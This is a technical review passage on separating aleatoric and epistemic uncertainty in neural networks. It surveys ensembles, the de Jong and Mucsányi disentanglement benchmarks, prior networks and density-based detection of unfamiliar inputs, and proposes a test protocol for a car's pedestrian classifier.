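For linear models in general, Young shows that the ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x outside the directions covered by the training data. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct one, and this factor can be arbitrarily large or small.

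In simulations with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 models, the observed variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. The observed variance equalled the correct variance only when the starting weights had the same spread as the true ones.

The formula weakens the detection claim less than it weakens a claim about the amount of uncertainty. The factor ‖Px‖² appears in both the ensemble's variance and the correct one, so in this linear model the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly. A monitor could use that ranking, but its alarm threshold would depend on α. Deep networks are not linear, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall between his two cases, so even the ranking needs testing.

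To check whether the epistemic estimate depends on the scale of the starting weights, one can retrain the ensemble with starting weights half as large, then twice as large, and compare the estimates on the same unfamiliar pictures. New seeds at the same scale would not reveal this dependence, because a large enough ensemble would give nearly the same estimate each time. One remedy, which Young attributes to work by Osband and colleagues in 2018, is to draw the starting weights from a distribution that expresses real prior beliefs and tie training to those weights.

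### Figures that shrink in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights. They found that the epistemic estimate collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data. One might expect it to rise with model size, because a larger network can represent more patterns, so the same amount of data should leave its weights less certain. Either result is a problem for the velomobile, where a large network has only a handful of examples. Christensen and colleagues found a similar fall in their image classifiers, and the limits of the entropy formula explain part of it.

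Kirsch offers a further explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024). If each member of an ensemble is the average of many networks, the members will agree even when the networks inside them do not. He suggests that a wide network behaves like such an average without being designed to.

Suppose again that half of all small networks return 0.99 for a picture and half return 0.01. A large ensemble of these networks has an epistemic estimate of 0.637 nats. If each member is instead the average of 100 such networks, the members' outputs mostly fall within 0.05 or 0.1 of one half, and the estimate drops to about 0.005 nats. Total uncertainty barely changes, because the disagreement is now inside the members, where the formula counts it as aleatoric.

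Kirsch's remedy, which he presents as a first step, is to extract smaller networks from the large one and measure how much they disagree. The hypothesis about wide networks is plausible but harder to establish than the effect of averaging, which follows from arithmetic.

A developer can check whether the epistemic estimate shrinks with network size by training small, medium and large networks on the same pictures and comparing their estimates for velomobiles. A lower estimate in the larger networks is an improvement only if their loss on labelled velomobile pictures is also lower. If the loss stays the same while the epistemic estimate falls and the aleatoric estimate rises, the uncertainty has only moved from one estimate to the other.

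### Errors that every network shares

Even a perfect measure of how predictions vary would miss an error that all the networks have in common. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the correct average, and variance is how much predictions scatter around their average. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic, but the usual epistemic estimate includes only variance.

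For example, five networks might estimate the distance to a pedestrian on a steep road as 19.8, 19.9, 20, 20.1 and 20.2 metres, when the correct distance is 25 metres. The variance is 0.02 square metres, so the estimates appear almost exact, but the squared bias is 25 square metres. If the measurements used as labels have noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the expected squared error is 1 + 25 + 0.02 = 26.02 square metres.

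The bias also raises the aleatoric figure. The networks learn the size of the noise from their own errors, so if they make the same mistake on steep roads during training, they learn a noise variance of about 26 instead of 1. The developer then sees an aleatoric figure of 26 and an epistemic figure of 0.02. The total is correct, but the split treats an error that comes almost entirely from the model as noise, which would be a serious mistake in an acceptance claim.

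Jiménez and colleagues produced this failure with an ensemble on their artificial curve, which was complicated with almost no noise on the left and simple but noisy on the right. The ensemble fit the left side poorly, but its estimates there were too high for noise and low for epistemic uncertainty. With 100 training examples, the average bias over the whole test set was 0.147, while the epistemic variance was 0.007, a standard deviation of only 0.084. With 500 examples, the bias was 0.100 and the standard deviation about 0.063.

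They attribute the bias to regularisation, which in ordinary networks means the techniques that stop a network from fitting every random quirk of its training data. The bias can therefore occur even in a network large enough to represent the true curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman set model bias aside on the grounds that deep networks can fit almost anything, but that reason doesn't cover this case.

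Retraining with new seeds will not reveal an error that all the networks share, and neither will the training-set check. In these experiments, the epistemic figure fell as data accumulated, as it should, while the predictions on the left remained far from correct. A developer has to compare the predictions with labelled test data, separately for difficult conditions such as steep roads. The developer can also weaken the regularisation or train a more flexible network. If the aleatoric figure and the loss on new test data both then fall, part of the supposed noise was bias.

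Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is sensible for the ensembles in their tests, but not for every method. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty from the shape of the loss around the trained weights, gave an epistemic variance of 4.2. That was about a hundred times the reference variance, and far more than bias could explain. Under Young's formula for starting weights, an ensemble's estimate can also be too high.

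### Uncertainty about weights that does not matter

An epistemic estimate can also be high when there is nothing left to learn about the predictions. Young cites a 2026 paper by David Rügamer, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, which studies networks whose weights remain uncertain even after the data have determined the function each network computes.

A model that predicts w₁w₂x has this property. If the data establish that the correct output is always 6x, the weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. More data can't distinguish between these pairs, but they all give the same prediction for every input. Young calls this the dual of his own problem, where the remaining uncertainty does affect the prediction.

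A developer who measures the spread of the weights would therefore report uncertainty that more data can't remove and that doesn't affect any prediction. To check for this, the developer can train networks from several seeds on increasing amounts of data and compare their weights and outputs. If the weights stay far apart while the outputs converge, including on pictures unlike those in the training set, the spread of the weights doesn't indicate whether the car can rely on a prediction.

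## Testing whether the two figures come apart

Retraining a network and tracking its epistemic estimate tests only half of the split. The acceptance and improvement claims depend on two figures that respond to different causes. The aleatoric figure should be high for images that people label differently and stay about the same as the training set grows. The epistemic figure should be high for unfamiliar inputs, fall as the training set grows, and stay about the same when the labels become noisier.

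Researchers mostly score these tests with two statistics. Rank correlation compares two rankings of the same pictures, such as by aleatoric figure and by how much people disagreed about the label. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar pictures flagged against the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher figure than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

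The 2026 revision of *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for testing whether the aleatoric and epistemic figures are separate. Consistency means that each figure rises with its own kind of uncertainty. Orthogonality means that neither figure responds to the other kind, beyond what any link between the two kinds would explain.

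They prove that passing the consistency tests does not show that the two figures separate noise from ignorance, because total uncertainty rises with both. If noise and ignorance vary independently and by equal amounts across pictures, the total has a correlation of 0.71 with each. A developer who reported the total as both figures would therefore pass both tests.

### Early tests on a curve and on faces

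Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared four methods by eye. They trained small networks on 1,000 points with inputs from 0 to 10, taken from a curve whose noise grows with the input, and tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. The true noise keeps growing beyond 10, but the aleatoric figure stayed flat for the ensemble and for Flipout, which draws each weight from a learned bell curve.

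Their second test used photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each photograph, each choosing one of eight emotions. On the five test pictures with the most disagreement, the aleatoric output mostly resembled the spread of human labels, while the epistemic output varied considerably between methods. Flipout's epistemic figure was zero on all five, even where its answer was wrong. They concluded that the two figures interact, that ensembles separate them best, and that Flipout is unsuitable for this purpose.

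These results are now mostly of historical interest. Five pictures and a set of plots can reveal a gross failure but cannot rank methods, and later tests reversed the verdict on Flipout. The flat noise estimate has held up better as a warning. Kirchhof et al.'s *Position* explains it by citing Hüllermeier's point that epistemic uncertainty about an input includes uncertainty about how noisy it is. Even a good method therefore has little basis for estimating the deer's aleatoric uncertainty.

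### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, covering 18 methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. Twelve of these methods produce a second-order distribution that the usual formulas can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They took the true aleatoric uncertainty of each image to be the entropy of the labels that several people had given it. For unfamiliar inputs, they corrupted ImageNet images enough to reduce accuracy by 27%.

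On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two figures ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. An alternative formula gave similar results.

They also tried each figure on the other's task. The aleatoric figure was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting corrupted photographs, and the epistemic figure tracked human disagreement notably well. Neither task was solved. For almost all methods, the rank correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46, although ties in the human labels keep the highest possible value below 1.

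Corrupted photographs are a doubtful test of epistemic uncertainty, however, because a network may have learned from its training pictures that blurred or badly compressed images are ambiguous. In that case, a higher aleatoric figure is correct. De Jong and colleagues therefore removed a class from the training set and used it as the unfamiliar input. Averaged over four datasets, ensembles with the entropy formula had an AUROC of 0.743 for the aleatoric figure and 0.741 for the epistemic one. With dropout, the values were 0.717 and 0.649. Christensen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they held out classes, so the corruptions don't account for it.

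This counts against the usual form of the detection claim. A monitor may still catch some unfamiliar objects, but these data give a developer no reason to prefer the epistemic figure for detecting them.

Mucsányi and colleagues did find one pair of figures that were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The epistemic figure was a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture lies from the training classes in the network's internal features. The aleatoric figure was the entropy of an ordinary single network. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of corrupted pictures and had no relation to human disagreement, as one would want from an epistemic figure. But Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and it was no longer the best detector when the corruptions were one step stronger.

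Uncertainty estimates that don't separate the two kinds did better on the benchmark. On ImageNet, most methods could distinguish likely errors from likely correct answers, and this ability hardly declined as corruption pushed accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, it declined along with accuracy. One figure might be enough for a car that only needs to detect when its classifier is unreliable, if the car's makers test that figure on their own data.

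### When the figures should be correlated

The high correlations don't prove that the split failed, because hard inputs may be both noisy and rare. Night pictures are blurrier than daytime ones, and the training set also has fewer of them if the fleet drives mostly by day. Both figures should then be high at night. De Jong and colleagues prove more generally that if the two true uncertainties are correlated across a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too.

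Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous pictures than clear ones, so some correlation is unavoidable. To estimate how much, they compared human disagreement with the networks' epistemic figures and found rank correlations of at most 0.45. They also corrupted the pictures to raise epistemic uncertainty, which should have weakened the correlation between the two figures, but on ImageNet it fell only slightly.

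The correlation of 0.45 is a rough guide, not an upper limit. A few human labels give only an imprecise measure of ambiguity, which would make the correlation too low, while any data noise that the epistemic figure picks up would make it too high. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.45 and 0.99.

If the two figures rank the pictures almost identically, a developer will select nearly the same pictures by sorting on either one. Even if the correlation is legitimate, the split then gives no reason to treat one group of pictures as noise and another as missing knowledge. A high correlation therefore shows that the split is of little use on that dataset, but it does not show that the estimates are wrong. Testing whether they are wrong requires changing one cause of uncertainty while holding the other fixed.

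### Changing one cause at a time

De Jong and colleagues tested this with two experiments. In the first, they trained networks on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the training set, which should change only the epistemic uncertainty. In the second, they shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples in steps of ten percentage points, which adds noise but leaves the inputs unchanged. In both experiments, they used the loss of accuracy as a proxy for the true rise in uncertainty.

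The uncertainty disentanglement error combines the results in one score. For each figure, it takes the amount by which the correlation with its own cause falls short of 1 and the absolute value of the correlation with the other cause, then averages the four quantities. A perfect pair scores 0. Reporting total uncertainty as both figures would score about 0.5, because the total should have a correlation near 1 with both causes. Two figures unrelated to either cause would also score about 0.5, so 0.5 is a convenient baseline.

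The table gives the average error over four datasets: small photographs, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine, and brain recordings. DropConnect works like dropout but switches off individual weights. The last column uses Kendall and Gal's approach to classification, in which each network outputs a mean and a variance for each class's score.

| Method | Entropy formula | Mean and variance of class scores |
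|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

Kendall and Gal's approach does no better on average than reporting total uncertainty for both figures, whichever method produces the networks. The entropy formula does better, but not by much. Flipout, which the 2022 comparison advised against, has the lowest average in both columns.

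Most methods passed the consistency tests with the entropy formula but failed on orthogonality. On the small photographs, the aleatoric figure rose for every method as the training set grew, though the noise had not changed. Alamri and colleagues found that networks trained on few examples were overconfident, which would produce this rise. A developer who trains on a small set may therefore underestimate the noise.

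The most favourable result comes from ImageNet, where de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks from scratch. The epistemic figure was close to ideal, with a correlation of about 0.97 with the loss of accuracy from smaller training sets and only 0.015 with the loss from label noise. The aleatoric figure followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also tracked the effect of training-set size, with an absolute correlation of 0.947. The pairwise comparison of networks and a variance-based measure did worse than mutual information, because their epistemic figures also responded to label noise, with correlations of 0.687 and 0.635.

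To save computation, each ImageNet experiment used only four settings, each run once. With four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1, so a value of 0.015 is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. On CIFAR-10, four settings gave a total error within about 0.05 of the value from ten settings, which is some support for the overall score but weaker support for any one of its parts.

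The good epistemic result also depended on training from scratch. When three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the epistemic figure became very small and the error rose to 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Each figure had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause it was not meant to measure. This may be partly because the copies started from the same weights.

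In the fine-tuned networks, the aleatoric figure fell as the training set grew, the failure that undermines the acceptance claim. Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network for ImageNet but trained their CIFAR-10 network from scratch, which de Jong and colleagues suggest may explain some of the differences between the results on the two datasets. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network can't rely on results for networks trained from scratch.

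All these scores are also limited because De Jong and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, while a car has to act on one picture at a time. They accept that separation of the averages doesn't guarantee separation for individual inputs.

### A benchmark with known true values

Nobody knows the true noise or epistemic uncertainty for a real photograph. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the inputs from 13 real data tables and replacing the outputs. They draw a random function from a known distribution, calculate its value for each row and add noise of known size. Because they know the distribution, they can also calculate which functions remain plausible after a given training sample.

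The true aleatoric uncertainty is then the variance of the noise. For the epistemic part, they use the squared error that one should expect from the network's prediction, apart from noise, averaged over the functions that remain plausible. This has two components:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible values + (their mean − the network's prediction)²

Suppose the plausible distances to a pedestrian are 18, 20 and 22 metres, each equally likely, and the network predicts 23. The variance of the distances is 2.7 square metres and the squared gap between the prediction and their mean is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 11.7. Most of this comes from the squared gap, which is the kind of bias that Jiménez and colleagues found ensembles do not capture.

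The benchmark has 312 tasks, covering three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on these tasks, repeating each task with ten random seeds. The rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic figure and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric one. If the estimated and true values follow a bivariate normal distribution, a method with a rank correlation of 0.69 puts about 75% of pairs of inputs in the right order, and a method with 0.16 puts about 55% in the right order.

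The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and a version of the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) did best on both figures. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose spread grows away from the training data. SNGP places one on top of a neural network and constrains the network's layers so that inputs that are far apart stay apart in its internal features. SNGP's epistemic figure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the truth. A similar method without the constraint, and with a differently built output layer, reached only 0.38. Evidential networks were among the worst, as one would expect from the earlier proofs.

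Adding the constraint to other networks raised the epistemic correlation by about 0.10 for methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features. It made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

Every method's epistemic figure was closer to the variance of the plausible functions than to the full target. Methods did better when the true function came from a family like the one they assume, but the best and worst methods stayed the same. There is now direct evidence that some methods recover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moderately well, with the important exception of errors in the prediction itself.

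The benchmark also settles part of the argument about correlation. The true noise and the variance of the plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's two figures had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more closely correlated than the true values. One tree-based method's figures had a correlation of 1.00, so they gave exactly the same ranking. The methods' excess over the true correlation was often small when the variance was the target, but it was larger with the full target. Low correlation did not guarantee accuracy, since the methods with the least excess were not the closest to the true values.

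Finally, Wizgall and colleagues checked whether a detection test could replace the direct comparison. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic figure to pick out red ones. Red wines are chemically far from white ones, so the team repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | All wines | Matched for distance |
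|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, a simple distance measure did as well as the best uncertainty methods. After matching, the red wines still differed in their combinations of features, and a classifier trained on both colours could easily identify them. But the two estimators that had done best on all wines were now close to guessing, and the ensemble did best. A car's monitor could likewise react to an object unlike anything in the training set but miss one that combines familiar features in a new way. A single detection test can't establish that the monitor detects both kinds of object.

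These results come from predicting numbers from tables, which is the main reason not to extend them to the pedestrian classifier. Wizgall and colleagues did not test classification, and the networks behind one of their three families of functions were small. Success on artificial data may also fail to transfer to real data. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *ValUES* that separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked on simulated data but did not reliably work on real data.

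### Separation with extra training signals

Some recent systems make the two figures behave differently by training or adjusting them separately. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes one for text. Before it classifies a restaurant review, the model estimates a set of human-readable concepts, such as whether the review praises the food or the service. Five small predictors estimate each concept, and their disagreement is the epistemic figure. A separate output, trained on how often human annotators could not tell what the review implied, gives the aleatoric figure.

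On the restaurant reviews, the aleatoric figure had a rank correlation of 0.785 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. The epistemic figure correlated modestly with errors, at 0.287. The model was right 56.6% of the time on clear texts where the predictors disagreed, and 85.7% of the time on ambiguous texts where they agreed. A single uncertainty score could have hidden that difference.

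In another test, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the values of the five most uncertain concepts with correct ones. On film reviews with 20 concepts, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points when they chose the concepts by epistemic uncertainty and by 19.1 points when they chose by aleatoric uncertainty, so the two figures clearly led to different choices. The usual advice is to ask a person where epistemic uncertainty is high, but here that helped much less. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that ambiguous concepts matter more to the final answer. They report a similar gap for restaurant reviews, but that dataset has only four concepts, which is hard to reconcile with correcting five.

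The strong aleatoric result depends on the extra labels. Without the separate output, the correlation with annotators' uncertainty fell from 0.785 to 0.356. Training that output to predict noise without annotators' labels gave a correlation of 0.523. These results are good evidence that a developer with repeated human labels can build a useful ambiguity score, but not that disagreement among ordinary networks can be split into the same two parts.

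*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an ensemble after training, using two constants and only ordinary labels. One constant makes every network more or less confident. The other moves the networks' scores closer to their mean or further from it, which changes how much the networks disagree. The developer tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on validation data. This method can raise one of the two uncertainty figures while lowering the other, whereas adjusting only the total would move both in the same direction.

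They applied it to ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text-classification datasets, each in a full version and a version with 10% of the training data. With the full data, the average epistemic figure was lower on all six datasets for ensembles of 50 models, and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric figure did not fall consistently. The adjusted ensembles also predicted better, with up to 15% lower log loss.

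This is more general than the concept model because it works without labels for ambiguity. But it covers only the data-size half of the test, and only for averages over a dataset. The log loss used to select the constants is computed on the combined prediction, so a correct split lowers the loss only where it improves that prediction. The second constant multiplies differences between networks, so it can't help when all five networks return 0.02 for the deer.

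### A test protocol for an assessor

An assessor could ask the developer for the following tests, with pass marks agreed in advance. The developer should run them on the network that will go into the car, starting from the same pretrained weights if it uses any, and on pictures from the streets where the car will drive. Standard benchmark results are a poor substitute. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of 13 tasks.

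1. **Vary the amount of data.** Train the ensemble on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pictures, and train for longer on the smaller sets so that those networks don't stop short. The epistemic figure should fall and the aleatoric figure should stay level. If the aleatoric figure falls too, the acceptance claim is in trouble.
2. **Vary the label noise.** With all the pictures, replace 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training labels with random ones. The aleatoric figure should rise and the epistemic figure should stay level. The run with full data and clean labels serves both tests, so an ensemble of five needs 35 trained networks for one repetition. Repeat the runs if the budget allows, and compare the disentanglement error with the 0.5 that printing the total twice would score.
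3. **Compare the figures with human disagreement.** Have several people label a sample of pictures that includes difficult night scenes. The aleatoric figure should follow their disagreement, picture by picture, more closely than the epistemic figure does. People may also disagree because a distinction is hard to learn, so this test needs the first two beside it.
4. **Try at least two kinds of unfamiliar input.** One should be far from the training pictures, such as animals. The other should combine familiar features in new ways and be matched to ordinary pictures for distance. Report the AUROC of the epistemic figure next to those of the aleatoric figure, the total and a simple distance measure. If one of these does as well, the detection claim should rest on that measure instead.
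5. **Report the cases that matter separately.** Give the results for velomobiles, night pictures and other hazardous cases as well as the averages, together with the log loss on correct labels. Report the rank correlation between the two figures too, but don't use it as a pass mark.

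## Deciding whether unfamiliar inputs need a third category

Some of the worst test results for the aleatoric–epistemic split came from unfamiliar inputs, because the aleatoric estimate often detected them as well as the epistemic estimate did. Several researchers have concluded that unfamiliarity is a third kind of uncertainty, but they disagree about whether to look for it in the classifier's own output, in a separate model of the inputs, or outside every model the developer has built.

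### Distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use "distributional uncertainty" for uncertainty due to a mismatch between the training data and the input, and "epistemic" or "model" uncertainty for uncertainty about the network's weights. An ensemble's disagreement mixes the two, and Malinin and Gales wanted a system to be able to respond to each differently.

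Their model has three levels. If μ stands for the class probabilities at an input x, θ for the weights and D for the training data, the prediction is

P(class | x, D) = ∫∫ P(class | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The first factor is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which remains even when μ is known. The second is distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about μ at this input when the weights are fixed. The third is uncertainty about the weights.

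A prior network outputs the middle factor directly. Like the evidential networks described earlier, it returns one positive number α for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution. With α₀ for their sum, the predicted probability of class c is α_c/α₀, and the figures are:

- total = −Σ (α_c/α₀) ln(α_c/α₀)
- data = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ (α_c/α₀) ψ(α_c + 1)
- distributional = total − data

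Here ψ is the digamma function. For whole numbers, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant, which cancels. For outputs of 1, 1 and 1, the data part is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1, or 0.833 nats.

Suppose the three classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car.

| Network's output | Intended meaning | Total | Data | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1 | Clearly a pedestrian | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
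| 100, 100, 100 | Familiar but ambiguous | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Unfamiliar | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

The last two outputs predict the same probabilities and have the same total uncertainty, but the distributional part is 80 times as large for the unfamiliar picture. However, the formula is the usual mutual information, so it has the usual defect of counting too much uncertainty as noise, in this case three quarters of the uncertainty about the unfamiliar picture.

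### Training a network to be uncertain

Ordinary training cannot favor one of the last two rows over the other, because both have the same loss on every label. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network to output a narrow Dirichlet distribution around the correct class for ordinary training pictures and the flat one for unfamiliar pictures.

The second target requires examples of unfamiliar pictures. Nobody has a representative sample of all such pictures, so Malinin and Gales used substitutes. They generated artificial images with a simple statistical model for a network trained on handwritten digits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of a hundred other classes.

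With the CIFAR-10 network, the prior network's mutual information detected unfamiliar pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.837 for dropout. But dropout wasn't trained on any unfamiliar pictures, so part of the gap may come from the prior network's extra data. The prior network's total uncertainty also scored 0.982, so separating out the distributional part didn't improve detection on this test.

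Malinin and Gales attribute this to the datasets, which contain few ambiguous pictures. To create ambiguity, they added heavy noise to the digits in both training and testing, then tested the network on characters from other alphabets. Differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution itself, had an AUROC of 0.998, while mutual information had 0.223, far worse than guessing. Both measures came from the same network and were supposed to capture distributional uncertainty, so adding the category did not settle which formula to use.

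The experiments also didn't separate all three kinds of uncertainty. The network had a single set of weights, which removes the third level of the model, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper therefore contained no model uncertainty.

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found that their 2018 training loss made ambiguous pictures look unfamiliar. Suppose each of three labels is correct for a picture a third of the time. The old loss in effect trained the network to match three narrow peaks at once, one for each class. A single Dirichlet distribution can only do this by spreading out, as it would for an unfamiliar picture. The new loss averages the targets instead. Targets of (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101) average to about 34 for each class, which gives a single peak in the middle. On CIFAR-10, the change cut the error rate from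 14.7% to 7.5%.

Detection still depended on which data stood in for unfamiliar inputs during training. A prior network trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the stand-in, perfectly detected pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. On CIFAR-10 pictures its AUROC was only 0.578, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 0.765. Malinin and Gales attributed the poor result to the classifier and the choice of stand-in data, not the loss.

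The 2019 paper no longer treats distributional uncertainty as a separate category. It calls it "knowledge uncertainty" and gives "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) treats prior networks as a form of evidential deep learning and cites later versions for predicting numbers and for copying an ensemble into one network.

For the car, this approach means showing the network animals during training and teaching it to give high uncertainty for them. That may be a good idea, and it supports the claim that the network will flag animals and things that resemble them, but it gives little reason to expect the network to flag a fallen mattress.

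### Domain uncertainty

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, look for unfamiliarity in the input instead of the output. They ask how probable the new picture and its label are together, given the training data:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

The first factor is the density of the input, meaning how common such pictures are in the training distribution. It doesn't depend on the label or the classifier, and the paper calls the uncertainty it expresses domain uncertainty. The second factor is the ordinary prediction, which contains both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

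Each kind of uncertainty points to a different problem. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the inputs probably lack a relevant variable. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, the class of models may be too restrictive. If domain uncertainty dominates, the system is receiving anomalous inputs often enough to suggest that the world has changed since training.

They illustrate the difference with a curve that has few data points between 0.2 and 0.4. Domain uncertainty is high in this gap, but the networks in an ensemble disagree little because the data on either side have a clear shape, and all the networks fit much the same line between them. This is a weakness of ensembles, but it doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong concept. A Gaussian process, whose spread grows away from the data, could give higher epistemic uncertainty in the same gap.

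*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) makes the stronger case that any meaningful analysis must include the density of the input, because every measure based on the predicted labels is calculated as if the input were valid. The number of classes and networks also limits how high those measures can go, so inputs with very different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar values.

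The main experiment, run five times with different seeds, used ensembles of five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 pictures and 20% house numbers. The house numbers mostly had high total uncertainty, but so did many CIFAR-10 pictures, and the epistemic estimates were not systematically higher for the house numbers. At a given aleatoric value, the average epistemic estimate even fell as the share of house numbers rose. Detection was worse still when noisy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures replaced the house numbers.

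They then removed the most uncertain pictures step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking the pictures by the epistemic score gave the lowest accuracy. The aleatoric score did better, as did the highest class probability, which is the simplest score. A ranking that multiplied the prediction by the "true" density of the input did best by a clear margin.

That last result is weaker support than it appears. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, and Aldomà and colleagues present this ranking as an upper limit that no deployed system could compute. House numbers have no correct label among the ten classes, so any score that separates them out will improve accuracy on the remaining pictures. The experiment shows how much a perfect detector would help, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

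The networks were also poor by current standards, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A weak network makes uncertain predictions on many familiar pictures, which increases their overlap with unfamiliar ones. In the 2019 tests by Malinin and Gales, an ensemble of five networks with 93% accuracy detected the same house numbers with an AUROC of 0.895, using mutual information alone. The overlap in the newer experiment is therefore not a fixed property of ensembles, though they still miss unfamiliar inputs on which their networks confidently agree.

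### Why density is a doubtful alarm

A known objection to measuring input density concerns this same pair of datasets. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. They scored pictures in bits per dimension, roughly the storage needed for each colour value of each pixel, so a lower score means a more likely picture. CIFAR-10 test pictures scored 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so house numbers scored better by an average of about 3,300 bits per picture, even though the model wasn't trained on them.

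Two other types of density model failed in the same way, but a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variances of the pixel values in the two datasets. Aldomà and colleagues cite later work showing that such models tend to give simpler images higher densities. If that holds for street scenes, a monitor based on density could rate a view through thick fog as more ordinary than a clear one.

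*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes these models' poor detection of unfamiliar inputs to particular network designs and incomplete optimisation. If those are the causes, better models could solve the problem. The paper also reports that a multivariate Gaussian, a much simpler density model, was highly competitive at detecting such inputs.

A second objection would apply even after that improvement. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the exact density can mislead, because it depends on how the input is represented. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A reading of 0.9 then has nine times the density of a reading of 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If the engineer records x² instead, no information is lost, but the density is now the same everywhere and neither reading stands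 out. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of this kind can give the points any ranking. A density threshold therefore relies on an assumption about which representation is right, and Le Lan and Dinh ask developers to state that assumption.

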